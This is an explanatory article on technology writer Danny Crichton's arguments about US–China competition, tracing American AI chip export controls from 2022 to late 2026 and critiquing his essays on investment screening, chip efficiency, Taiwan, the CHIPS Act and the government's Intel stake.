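# Danny Crichton on US–China technology competition and chip export controls

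## Danny Crichton and the chip controls he writes about

Danny Crichton is a technology writer who edits the publications of Lux Capital, a venture capital firm, and is a fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank. Much of his work is about competition between the United States and China over technology, especially semiconductors. Since October 2022 the American government has used export controls, which forbid selling certain goods or know-how abroad or require a licence to do so, to keep the most capable AI chips out of China. Crichton has argued against that policy almost from the start. The date of each of his essays matters because the policy has changed direction several times under two presidents, and the controls he criticised in 2023 differ from those of December 2026.

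### From Seoul to Lux Capital

Crichton studied mathematical and computational sciences at Stanford, and in 2011 won a Fulbright scholarship to South Korea. There he researched the country's startups and the industrial policy behind them (government support for chosen industries through subsidies, taxes, purchases or trade rules), according to Manhattan Institute and Lux Capital biographies, both titled *Danny Crichton*. He later reported from Seoul as a foreign correspondent and became managing editor of TechCrunch, a news site about startups, where he spent six years. His employer credits him with more than 1,000 stories and longer analyses from his reporting years, many of them on semiconductors, data centres and technology relations between America and Asia. He has also worked as an early-stage investor at the venture firms General Catalyst and Charles River Ventures.

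Crichton joined Lux Capital at the end of 2021 and in January 2022 launched "Securities", a weekly newsletter that later added a podcast. The title was a pun on finance and safety. In the first issue, published on the firm's website, he called security the bedrock of innovation. He wrote that founders take risks when they have their health and some economic cushion, and that liberal democracies need defensive technologies to hold out against "rising militaristic totalitarian regimes". His criticism of the chip controls therefore does not come from indifference to Chinese military power.

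In April 2024 the newsletter "Securities" became "Riskgaming", after the role-playing exercises that Crichton had begun to design, in which each player gets a job, a set of incentives and a crisis to negotiate. In Lux Capital's *Riskgaming*, he wrote that one early scenario dealt with the ethics of doing business in China, and that another had technology executives and generals swap jobs for a day. By then he had also taken up the Manhattan Institute fellowship. He announced it in Lux Capital's *DC, Japan, and Space*, along with his first feature for the institute's magazine, *City Journal*, which attacked Washington's treatment of the technology industry. The newsletter has since moved to Substack, and in Lux Capital's *The Pessimistic Turn in Reindustrialization* Crichton attributed the move to the upkeep of Lux's own system.

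The podcast is less direct evidence of his views, because most episodes are interviews and the thesis under discussion usually belongs to the guest. In September 2025, for example, Dan Wang came on to discuss his book *Breakneck*, which contrasts a China run by engineers with an America run by lawyers. The show released 45 episodes in 2025 but seems to have become inactive since. In early September 2026, the newest episode in its Spotify listing, which includes Lux Capital's *How America holds it all together* (2025), was dated 25 February. Lux Capital still listed Crichton as partner for research and editor-in-chief of all its media in late November 2026.

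Lux invests in technology startups, which is relevant when judging Crichton's arguments about investment rules. A venture firm gets its money back when a company it has backed is sold or listed on a stock market, so limits on who may invest in or buy such companies directly affect its income. But Lux also backs companies that may well gain from rivalry with China. Bloomberg's *Lux Capital Raises $1.5 billion for Its Largest Ever Fund* (2026) reported that the firm was among the first investors in the weapons maker Anduril and planned to back more national security companies. Crichton works on the research side of the firm, and Lux lists its investing partners separately.

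### What an AI chip is and who makes it

An AI model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters. Training the model means adjusting those numbers, and running it means repeatedly multiplying them by others. An ordinary processor does a handful of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip does thousands. Larger models need more computing power. A model with 1 million parameters can run on a $15 hobbyist computer, as Crichton pointed out in a 2023 issue of his newsletter for Lux Capital, whereas Google's PaLM, a language model with 540 billion, needed a full data centre. Developers of the largest models therefore connect thousands of AI chips. The cluster's performance depends on how fast each chip calculates, receives data from its memory and sends results to other chips, and American officials have based their rules on these speeds.

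Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the world's AI chips but does not manufacture them. It relies mainly on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which runs the most advanced chip factories, known as fabs. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, has said "No TSMC, no Nvidia," a quotation included in a Domino Theory article on Nvidia's dependence on Taiwan. TSMC makes the H200, the Nvidia chip at the centre of the recent rule changes, on its 4-nanometre process. The figure refers to a generation of manufacturing technique and no longer measures any particular part of the chip.

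TSMC in turn depends on other companies' chipmaking equipment. To make a chip, a fab projects light through a patterned mask onto a disc of silicon, etches away or deposits material along the pattern, and repeats this for dozens of layers. The Dutch company ASML makes the projecting machines, called lithography machines. Doomberg's *Trump Card* described ASML as having a near monopoly on the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). EUV's shorter wavelength can draw finer lines than the older deep ultraviolet light (DUV). American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, and Tokyo Electron in Japan, make most of the machines for etching and depositing. Finally, the chip goes into a package beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the US.

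This division of labour is why Washington can regulate chips that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American software or machinery, and every advanced fab uses both.

### The first controls, 2022 to 2024

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began to require a licence for selling advanced AI chips to China and said it would normally refuse one. The rule covered chips that met both of two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, which BIS calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it was working on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The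 second threshold was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which the A100 also met. Its faster successor, the H100, was well above both thresholds.

The other half of the 2022 rule dealt with China's ability to make such chips. BIS required licences for chipmaking equipment bound for Chinese fabs working at about the 14-nanometre generation or better, with similar limits for memory chips. It also forbade American citizens and residents to support those fabs without permission. The Commerce Department justified both halves by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to speed up military planning. It also cited surveillance and other human rights abuses. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls in 2023. The Dutch government had already kept ASML from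 shipping any EUV machine to China.

Nvidia responded to the chip thresholds with the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, so the A800 was legal. On 17 October 2023, BIS closed this gap by dropping the data-exchange test, so that a score of 4,800 was enough by itself. It also began to count performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that buyers could not get the same power by using many smaller chips. BIS extended the licensing requirement to more than 40 other countries through which chips might reach China, and to companies anywhere with a parent headquartered in China. The Commerce Department said it aimed to block ways around the 2022 rule, and it singled out the military uses of the largest AI models.

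Nvidia designed a chip for these limits too. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which the lowest tier of the new controls began. But its memory is faster than the H100's. The 2023 rule set no limit on memory speed, which matters a great deal for running a finished model.

On 2 December 2024 BIS extended its China export controls to high-bandwidth memory, 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three kinds of software. It also added 140 companies and organisations to its Entity List, a register of buyers to whom American firms may not sell without a licence. The official aim was to impair China's capacity to produce advanced chips for weapons and military AI. A month later, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. The Trump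 administration abandoned it in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

### Reversals, 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration first tightened the controls in April 2025, when it told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The government said buyers might use the chip in a Chinese supercomputer or divert it to one. By July the administration had assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, which Becher called a quiet reversal in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the change by saying that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best product and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also tied the decision to trade talks over Chinese rare-earth magnets.

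In August it became public that the price was a share of revenue, with Nvidia and its American rival AMD paying the government 15% of what they made from AI chip sales to China. TechInsights' *Sleepwalking towards conflict* called this an inverted tariff and described it as a shift from holding China back to staying ahead of it, since sales of weaker American chips would draw revenue away from Chinese chipmakers. That interpretation is generous, because the policy had gone in the opposite direction in April, but it matches the reason Lutnick gave.

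On 8 December 2025 Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. This gives it a score of roughly 15,800, more than six times that of the H20 and more than three times the 2022 limit. Trump said the decision would protect national security, support American jobs and preserve the country's lead in AI. It did not include Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

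BIS turned the announcement into a rule in mid-January 2026. For chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, it would review licence applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. These limits admit the H200 but not Blackwell. Sellers had to show that the exports would not cause shortages for American customers, and they could ship China no more than half the total processing power they sold in the United States. They also had to check who their buyers were and send the chips through an independent laboratory in the United States. Because chips from Taiwan had to enter the country for this testing, the government could collect its 25% as an import tariff. The Commerce Department said the conditions protected national security and domestic supply. Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*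 that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that very few H200s had reached China.

All these rules governed where a chip could go, but not who could use it remotely. A Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia processor could still rent time on one in a foreign data centre, a gap described in TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. In November 2026 the Commerce Department responded with an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. According to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026), the rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through overseas data centres, and it came as Trump was preparing to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

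Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported on 16 November that the rule places new limits on chip sales to data centres run by outside operators and adds five countries to those that need licences. It took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). BIS now treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export, so a Chinese company needs a licence to rent large blocks of them abroad. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), shipments already on their way on 19 November have until 21 December to arrive, and existing arrangements must be licensed or end by 17 February 2027.

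A Chinese AI developer in December 2026 can therefore seek to buy H200s under the January conditions, but is unlikely to be able to buy Blackwell chips and is losing the ability to rent them freely in another country. Chinese fabs remain under the equipment controls that began in 2022. Congress may add more controls. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) expected more legislation and named two bills. RASA, the Remote Access Security Act, would write control over rented chips into law, and MATCH concerns the chipmaking equipment that allied countries sell to China.

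## Crichton's case against restricting chip sales and investment

Crichton was arguing against restrictions on technology trade with China in June 2022, about four months before the first chip controls. His main target then was investment screening, in which the government reviews deals and can block them. He addressed the chip controls a year later and again in two recordings in spring 2025. In 2022 he thought restrictions could no longer do much to China, but by 2023 he thought they were changing what Chinese AI researchers worked on, to America's detriment.

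### Investment screening and the price of a startup

In his 2022 essay for Lux Capital, Crichton called exits, meaning the sale or stock market listing of startups, the keystone of a venture economy. Governments that want more startups often pay for incubators and shared offices, which he thought was the wrong focus. In his account, the prospect of a large payout draws founders, skilled staff and capital into risky work, so fewer people start companies when a policy reduces that payout.

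He applied this to the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA), which strengthened reviews by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). CFIUS is a group of government agencies that examines foreign purchases of American companies or of stakes in them. Crichton accepted the law's purpose of stopping adversaries from buying know-how in fields such as semiconductors and quantum computing. But he pointed out that it also reduces the capital available to those fields and the number of companies that can bid for a startup. The law also affects investors from allied countries, such as SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate whose Vision Fund was for a time the most prolific startup investor in the world and drew heavily on Middle Eastern state money. And the startups under review are the ones with the most technical risk, which often have the hardest time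 raising money.

In *Lazy tech analogies*, the podcast episode that accompanied the essay, Crichton explained how Chinese bidders can raise the price of American chip startups. If Intel and AMD are both interested in a startup and a Chinese company makes a higher offer, the founders can still sell to Intel, but Intel has to pay more.

In a hypothetical sale, Intel would pay up to $500 million for a company and AMD up to $400 million, so Intel can win with an offer just above $400 million. If a Chinese rival would pay $480 million, Intel has to offer about that much, so the founders gain about $80 million and the technology stays in America. But a Chinese rival willing to pay $600 million gets the company unless the government steps in. If Intel expects the government to step in every time, it has no reason to raise its offer. The extra bidder therefore raises prices only if Chinese buyers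 can sometimes win, which is the outcome Congress wanted to prevent. Crichton's argument is stronger for buyers from allied countries, such as SoftBank, whose purchases are less of a threat.

In June 2022 Congress was also debating whether to review American investment in China and other "foreign adversary" countries. Crichton quoted a Wall Street Journal report on a draft that would let the government restrict American money going into new plants, joint ventures and startups there. The draft covered semiconductors, batteries, pharmaceuticals, biotechnology, AI, quantum computing, financial technology and several other fields, which Crichton described as essentially everything but 15-minute delivery apps. He expected harm at every stage of a startup's life. Founders would have fewer sources of capital, the rules could block some of their sales, and a company with Chinese part-owners might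 be hard to sell. Investors would then drift to less regulated fields such as cryptocurrency. Founders would do the same, because building a company can take a decade or more and few of them want to spend it dealing with the Treasury Department.

The claim about capital is the weakest of these, because Crichton did not consider that an American fund that cannot invest in Shanghai may invest in a California company instead. Lost sales are a more direct cost. Congress left screening of outbound investment out of the law it passed that August, but the Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese chips, quantum computing and AI since January 2025.

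Under its "common prosperity" programme, Beijing was redistributing the wealth of large technology companies and curbing their power. Crichton said on the podcast that China had gone much further than the United States in restricting its own technology companies, and that it had wiped out an online education industry worth tens of billions of dollars. He took this as a reason for America to stay open. He argued that founders go where nobody will take their business away, an advantage that China had already given up and that Washington was beginning to give up in order to counter China.

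In spring 2023, Crichton applied similar reasoning to monitoring people. After a series of leaks to China, South Korea was building a database of its chip engineers to monitor their travel. In Lux Capital's *Brainwash Departures*, Crichton wrote that an engineer who wanted to sell secrets could do it in Mallorca instead of Beijing. He also argued that students would choose other careers once they saw that working in chips put them on the same kind of list as terrorists and drug lords. He predicted that such programmes would hollow out the industries that governments wanted to protect.

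### "Decades too late"

At the end of the 2022 essay, Crichton called China a serious threat, with a robust economy and a sophisticated industrial policy, but wrote that new restrictions were "decades too late". He argued that export controls and government reviews would have been very effective in the 1990s and 2000s, when China's internet market and technology industry were just getting started. In his view, the only question left was how to make America's startup economy stronger than everyone else's.

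Crichton did not explain why the window had closed. The best case for the claim is that a young industry depends on foreigners for money, parts and know-how, so a cutoff can stop it, while a mature one has its own capital, engineers and customers and can work on replacements. This is plausible for China's economy as a whole, but much less so for a particular product that China needs and cannot yet make. The essay does not discuss any such product, though the October 2022 rule focused on two, advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A control that comes too late to stop a rival may also still be worth having if a few years' delay matters, and Crichton did not discuss delay in 2022.

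### Scarce chips and efficient models

Crichton's essay on the chip controls, *Forcing China's AI researchers to strive for chip efficiency*, appeared in a newsletter issue called "Export Cooling". Lux Capital's page for the essay is undated, but Crichton mentions in it that Lux co-founder Josh Wolfe had given a talk at Stanford that week. The events site GarysGuide lists the talk for 31 May 2023, so the essay dates from about the start of June, nearly eight months after the controls took effect.

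Crichton started with the rising cost of leading AI models. Each new generation had more parameters than the last and needed more compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and some specialists thought the first $1 billion model was close. Chips, by contrast, had become cheaper for decades as manufacturers packed more transistors onto the silicon.

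Away from the leading models, however, researchers were learning to get more performance from a given amount of compute or money. Crichton mentioned better training techniques, more carefully chosen data, and better use of human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it on the ratings. He thought that a new model of equal performance might cost only tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. He considered model efficiency the most important trend to watch over the following 18 months and thought it would decide who made money from AI. If good models cost billions, a few giants such as Microsoft and Google would take most of the value, but if they became cheap, startups would have a chance.

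In the United States, the giants spent billions on scale, while startups with little money and few H100s worked on efficiency. Most of the talent went to the giants, where researchers had little reason to use less compute. According to Crichton, Chinese labs had to focus on efficiency because they could not match American companies' compute without Nvidia's A100 and H100.

Crichton argued that whoever leads in efficiency can offer consumer products that would be impractical or too expensive with the largest models, because developers can load an efficient model directly onto a phone or laptop, where it answers quickly and cheaply. He concluded that Washington was steering Chinese labs toward that market by cutting off the chips, "the exact opposite goal of American policymakers". He saw this as a classic result, since engineers who lack a resource have to be more creative, and that creativity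 often leads to the next great startup.

Crichton acknowledged that it was "a big assumption" that China was putting its entire weight behind efficiency. The shortage was also milder than he implied, since Nvidia, as he mentioned, was still offering Chinese customers the H800, an H100 slowed down in the same way as the A800.

A more serious difficulty is that efficiency and compute complement each other. A lab that learns to train a given model for a tenth of the money can use the savings to train a better one, and a lab with more chips gains more from the same discovery. American companies can also copy the methods Chinese labs publish. For the controls to end America's lead, Chinese labs would have to become more efficient than American ones and stay ahead long enough to win the customers. Crichton's best answer is his point about talent. Companies with plenty of money may neglect efficiency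 until a rival has already built products on it.

### A protected market and the case for cheap chips

In "Export Cooling", Crichton also argued that the United States was leaving a "bountiful green field of opportunity" to China's national champions by pulling out of the world's second-largest chip market, where American firms were clearly ahead. A Chinese chipmaker with an inferior product would normally lose the sale to Nvidia. Once American law keeps Nvidia out, Chinese customers have to buy the inferior chip, and their money pays for the design of a better one.

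A protected market helps a Chinese chipmaker only if the company can get its designs manufactured, and the 2022 rule restricted chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Crichton's argument is therefore stronger against the chip ban than against the equipment controls, though he did not separate the two.

His alternative was for America to dump chips on the market, as China had done with solar panels and electronics. Dumping means selling abroad at a very low price, often below cost, to drive out competitors. In his view, American chips would have been so fast and cheap that no Chinese manufacturer could have competed, even with Beijing's support.

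Crichton gave no prices or quantities and did not explain who would bear the losses. Nvidia had little reason to sell chips cheaply in China when, as he noted, American startups could not get enough H100s. The American government would probably have had to pay the difference, which would have meant subsidising Chinese AI, including any military use of it.

The plan also assumes that Beijing would let the chips in. In May 2026, China added an Nvidia gaming chip to its customs blacklist while Jensen Huang was in the country with Trump, according to a Financial Times report summarised in OODA Loop's *China banned Nvidia’s gaming chip during Jensen Huang’s visit*. The Chinese government wanted to support domestic chipmakers. It might have been less hostile to American chips if Washington had never cut them off, but a government with an industrial policy as determined as the one Crichton described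 in 2022 would still have had reason to protect its chipmakers.

The US government has not tried anything close to his proposal. Even the H200 sales it has permitted since January 2026 carry a 25% charge, which tends to make American chips more expensive in China.

Crichton agreed that the controls slow China's autonomous weapons and intelligence gathering, writing that "Export controls do that". He objected to them because he expected them to make the United States lose its leadership in the most important technology of the decade so far. "It's not a trade off I would have built trade policy on," he wrote. Someone who cares more about the military balance than about consumer applications could accept his whole analysis and still support the controls.

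### Whether the two essays agree

In 2022 Crichton doubted that export controls could hinder China's rise. A year later he wrote that without the best chips China "is limited in the work it can do" at the frontier of AI. These statements do not strictly contradict each other, because China could fall behind in frontier AI while its economy and its other industries kept growing. The October 2022 rule, which was far stricter than earlier controls, also came between the two essays.

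Still, Crichton had given ground. In 2022 he argued that the only question left for America was how to strengthen its own startups. In 2023 he accepted that controls could hold China back in both frontier AI and military uses, but argued that their drawbacks outweighed that benefit. This is a better argument, but it works only if the controls keep chips from China. If Chinese labs could buy all the good chips they wanted, they would feel no special pressure to economise, and Chinese chipmakers would have no protected market. Using both essays against the controls therefore means holding that they are too weak to stop China's rise but strong enough to redirect its engineers. That position is possible, but narrower than "decades too late".

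### The 2025 recordings

By spring 2025, a Chinese company seemed to fit Crichton's prediction. In December 2024, DeepSeek had released V3, a model that performed very well for the compute that went into it. On 1 April 2025, Crichton recorded Lux Capital's *For America, is big or open best for AI models?* with Jared Dunnmon, who had worked on AI at the Defense Department's Defense Innovation Unit and had just published "The Real Threat of Chinese AI" in *Foreign Affairs*.

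Dunnmon made the episode's main argument. V3 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, but its developer need not reveal the training data. Dunnmon compared this to getting the dish without the recipe. While trying the model over Christmas, he noticed that its documentation explained how to run it on Ascend chips from the Chinese company Huawei, which suggested to him how American chipmakers could lose. In his scenario, a cheap model that is good enough for most tasks wins users around the world. Its developer then adapts later versions to Chinese chips, which are worse than Nvidia's but also good enough. Money flows to Huawei and the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC instead of Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.

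Dunnmon's scenario goes further than Crichton's protected market, since Chinese chips could also win customers outside China. But Dunnmon proposed different remedies. He wanted the United States to support strong open models of its own, for example by giving researchers access to compute and by counting a company's open releases in its favour in antitrust cases. He also suggested that American labs keep a slightly better open model ready to release whenever a Chinese company put out a major one.

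Crichton also objected to "AI dumping", by which he meant state-subsidised data centres offering Chinese models for pennies on the dollar. He said a private company may sell at a loss at its own risk, but a state should not. He did not mention that he had recommended something similar for American chips two years earlier.

Crichton said that DeepSeek had clearly got access to enough Nvidia processors, and that China had been reducing its dependence on foreign technology for more than a decade. He cited research that found China had met about 90% of the targets in Made in China 2025, a state plan from 2015, though he allowed for some fudging. He also doubted that ASML's lead in EUV machines would hold China back for long, calling it "sort of a fake dam". He expected the West to discover suddenly that China could get around it. This was a hunch, prompted by a few weeks of discussion about Chinese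 progress.

They then discussed Stargate, OpenAI's project to build data centres, which Crichton put at $500 billion. Dunnmon favoured more compute but asked what else the money could buy, and thought $10 billion would achieve a lot if spent on open models. Crichton agreed that more compute is always better than less. He thought mathematical advances would make AI perhaps a hundred times more efficient, so compute would stop being the bottleneck until people found new uses for it and needed the data centres again.

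If the boom collapsed first, Crichton said, someone would buy the data centres out of bankruptcy and find a creative use for them. Google had bought up unused fibre-optic cable after the dot-com crash, and the savings made YouTube affordable to run. His only doubt was whether venture investors should pay for the data centres. He said that he and his colleagues talked every week about how scale and efficiency would combine, and that they did not know.

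This is more cautious than "Export Cooling" and creates a problem for that essay's main argument. If efficiency relieves a shortage of compute only temporarily, a country with fewer chips may catch up and then fall behind again once everyone has adopted the new methods. Crichton did not draw that conclusion, and he said nothing in favour of the controls. But if there is always a use for more compute, denying it to China always puts the country at some disadvantage.

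Crichton discussed the controls more directly on 13 May 2025, a month after the government had halted H20 sales, as a guest on Eric Tarczynski's technology podcast. According to Tarczynski's (2025) summary in *Will the NVIDIA Ban Actually Slow Down China?*, Crichton explained how Nvidia's chips still reached China through workarounds such as Singapore, and why the United States might be unable to prevent Chinese parity in AI if China's models kept catching up. They also discussed the importance of judging China's AI by outputs instead of inputs.

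An input here is something like the number of chips China obtains, and an output is how well its models perform. The distinction is a useful check on officials who count blocked shipments as success. But good Chinese models do not prove that the controls have failed, because the relevant comparison is with the models Chinese labs would have built with all the chips they wanted, which nobody can observe. Chips that leak through Singapore make the controls look weak, but they also complicate Crichton's argument, because they may partly explain why Chinese models perform so well. In that case, scarcity and the ingenuity it forces deserve less of the credit.

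## Taiwan, TSMC and making chips in America

Crichton would rather strengthen American technology than restrict China's. Chip manufacturing is the hardest test of that preference, because American chip designers depend on fabs in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. In 2021 Crichton opposed large subsidies for American fabs. By 2025 he supported the law that had funded those subsidies, though he still objected to the government owning part of a chipmaker.

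### How Taiwan came to lead

In autumn 2022 Crichton interviewed the historian Chris Miller about his book *Chip War* for Lux Capital's *There's always been a global race to develop chip technology*. As Miller told it, American firms first moved chip assembly abroad in the early 1960s, to Hong Kong. Taiwan's government courted American and Japanese companies to get the same work, because it created many jobs and at first required little skill. By the 1980s the island had thousands of experienced workers. It also drew on Chinese American and Taiwanese American engineers who had worked for companies such as Texas Instruments.

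Taiwan had a military motive as well. In the 1970s the United States was pulling back from Asia after Vietnam and moving towards recognising Beijing. Taiwanese officials doubted that Washington would defend them but, in Miller's paraphrase, knew that "the U.S. is willing to defend Texas Instruments".

Morris Chang, a Texas Instruments executive who knew Taiwan only from business trips, moved there and in 1987 founded TSMC to make chips that other companies designed. Most chip companies then designed and made their own. TSMC could combine many customers' orders, and the added production runs gave it more chances to find mistakes and raise the yield, the share of working chips on each wafer. By 2022, Miller said, replacing Taiwan's capacity would have taken a decade.

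### Whether trade ties bring safety

Crichton compared chips to the grain trade, which depends on open borders and falters when they close. Miller largely agreed, but said chips have more choke points, where one company or country controls a whole step. Crichton suggested each country would bring home enough production to feel less insecure. Each could still cut the other off, so in his view they "might as well work together".

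Miller was less sure. Building an iPhone takes American, Chinese and Taiwanese firms, and he thought this might or might not restrain their governments. He worried less about a full invasion of Taiwan than about a partial blockade or an attack on a small outlying island. Washington would then have to decide whether a small territory was worth risking the world's electronics supply.

Both countries have since tested this kind of leverage. In ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller* in early 2026, Miller said that China had proved more willing than America to bear economic pain, and that its rare-earth controls had worked even though they hurt China too. The H20 reversal of July 2025, which Lutnick tied to rare-earth magnets, fits that account. Mutual dependence acted as a restraint, as Crichton had expected, but Washington was the side that gave way.

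### "Labs over fabs"

Crichton, Miller and Schneider (2021) argued in *Labs Over Fabs* that Washington should pay for research and training instead of trying to bring most chip production home. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, a Philadelphia think tank, published the paper in March 2021 with money from the Korea Foundation. At the time, American chip controls still mainly targeted individual Chinese companies such as Huawei.

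Their case rested on a comparison of costs. A new fab for advanced processors could cost $20 billion, and an industry study estimated that the cost was about 30% lower in China, so closing the gap would take $6 billion for a single fab. In the 1980s, a research consortium backed by government and industry began funding work on chip-design software at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, where it spent $88 million over the years. The startups that followed merged into the three firms that now dominate the field. The comparison shows how much a well-placed grant can achieve, but it is biased towards research because the authors picked a programme they already knew had succeeded.

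Crichton and colleagues proposed 25 research centres run jointly by universities and companies, and scholarships for 5,000 undergraduates and 1,000 graduate students a year. America had about 68,000 computer hardware engineers and more than 1.4 million software engineers. Executives and officials complained that chip engineers cost too much, but Crichton and colleagues thought the engineers should earn more, because software firms were hiring away the best people.

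They wrote that defending Taiwan better would be smarter than duplicating TSMC's fabs, but gave no estimate of the cost. They also named earthquakes as a risk alongside war, and a stronger defence would not reduce the earthquake risk.

The paper also partly conflicts with Crichton's later claim that export controls came "decades too late". In 2021 he and his co-authors called American controls "still effective today", because every foreign fab needed American equipment. They also warned that cutting off Huawei had made China more determined to do without foreigners. But in his 2022 essay, published only 15 months later, Crichton did not explain what had changed.

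### What the CHIPS Act bought

President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022. According to Stratechery's *An Interview with Dan Kim and Hassan Khan About CHIPS*, the law provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies, $13 billion for research and training, and a 25% tax credit. Crichton said in 2025 that he was "generally in favor" of the law, and that parts of it, such as the regional innovation hubs, came directly from the 2021 paper. But most of the direct spending went to what the paper had advised against.

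Crichton discussed the difficulty of building fabs with Miller and Shahin Farshchi, a Lux partner, in Lux Capital's *How America builds the most expensive factories in the world*. The published description mentions the many construction workers and process engineers a fab needs, but does not attribute points to individual speakers. Brookings (2022) published an estimate that building a fab and bringing it to full production takes up to a year longer in America than in Asia, and warned that America lacked the engineers for its plans. Lack of scale is also a problem. Dan Kim, the former chief economist of the CHIPS programme, said Taiwanese suppliers had told him to come back when there was a third fab, because until then exporting from Taiwan made more sense for them.

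The largest awards went to Intel (up to $7.9 billion), TSMC ($6.6 billion), Micron (about $6.2 billion) and Samsung ($4.7 billion). Kim said grants typically covered 5 to 15% of a project's cost on top of the 25% tax credit, for a total of 30 to 40%. The 2021 paper was therefore about right on the cost of competing with Asia. Congress has since raised the credit to 35%.

The paper was also right that Arizona would get "second-best technology". TSMC planned to make 5-nanometre chips there, and the paper predicted that TSMC's Taiwanese fabs would reach 3 nanometres by the time the plant opened. They reached it about two years before the opening. But the second-best technology has turned out to be very useful. Kim said that after a rough start the Arizona plant was making 4-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's H200, at competitive yields.

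Kim helped design the programme and has reason to speak well of it, but he acknowledged its limits. When national security officials asked whether the money could free America from dependence on China and Taiwan, he answered, "With $39 billion, no." The chip industry invests about $150 billion a year. He preferred to measure security by how long the country would take to recover from a disruption. A company can take two to three years to qualify a chip at a new fab, so an American plant that already makes similar chips would shorten the recovery even if it could never replace Taiwan.

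This is a good reply to the 2021 paper, which treated the choice as either defending TSMC or duplicating it. A few fabs in Arizona fall far short of duplicating TSMC, but they would still give the US a head start in a crisis. They would not stay current for long, because TSMC develops its new processes in Taiwan.

Kim's experience also supports part of "Labs over Fabs". When he asked the head of SK Hynix, his former employer, what the South Korean government did that mattered most to chipmakers, the head said it invested in the workforce. Kim also said that Taiwan and South Korea subsidise fabs less than people think, and help mainly by requiring fewer permits and making rules more predictable.

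### Intel

In Lux Capital's *Intel, chips and America’s future*, released on 13 August 2025, Crichton said that no startup could take Intel's place. Silicon Valley usually relies on creative destruction, in which an old company fails and its best people start new ones. He said this does not work for fabs, because a fab costs tens of billions of dollars and a single EUV machine more than a quarter of a billion. He listed Intel's mistakes, including missing mobile phones, contract manufacturing and AI, but said there was no real backup if nobody saved the company.

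Crichton also worried about the people and suppliers around a fab. Workers learn much of the skill from one another rather than from textbooks, and a network of suppliers is very hard to rebuild once it breaks up. He wanted each industry concentrated in one excellent location. He cited shipbuilding, which he thinks America has lost for good, as an industry whose work politicians tried to spread over 20 states.

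His guest, Kyle Harrison of the venture firm Contrary Capital, was more insistent about Intel. In *Chips for America*, Yung and Harrison (2025) wrote that saving Intel might be the country's only hope of rebuilding its own chipmaking. Harrison said on the podcast that there was a risk of war with China within five years, which was too soon for startups to help. He wanted the government to offer chip designers large incentives to use Intel's fabs.

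Later that month Trump announced that the government would take 10% of Intel, an investment that Stratechery's *U.S. Intel* put at $8.9 billion. A few weeks later, in Lux Capital's *How compute and AI will create next-gen superapps*, Crichton called the deal "a catastrophe" and said he had never seen state capitalism succeed in the United States.

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, disagreed. He disliked state capitalism too, but expected Intel to be bankrupt by 2028 without more money. Intel was going to miss the production targets attached to its CHIPS money, and turning that money into shares was the fastest way to help. He thought of the stake as insurance. If there is a 10% chance of losing access to Taiwan, and Nvidia alone has annual revenue of more than $200 billion, the expected loss is over $20 billion a year, more than twice what the stake cost.

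Patel admitted that he had made up the 10%. He also assumed that Intel could make the missing chips, although it had failed to win a major outside customer for its newest process, 18A. Intel would therefore replace only some of those chips, and probably late. Even so, the possible loss is so large that partial insurance could be worth the price.

Farshchi agreed that American fabs were an expensive insurance policy, but saw no need for the government to own Intel when private investors had plenty of capital. SoftBank had agreed to invest $2 billion in Intel days before the government's deal, and Nvidia announced a $5 billion investment in September. Nvidia's investment is weaker evidence for his view because the government had already shown that it wanted Intel to survive.

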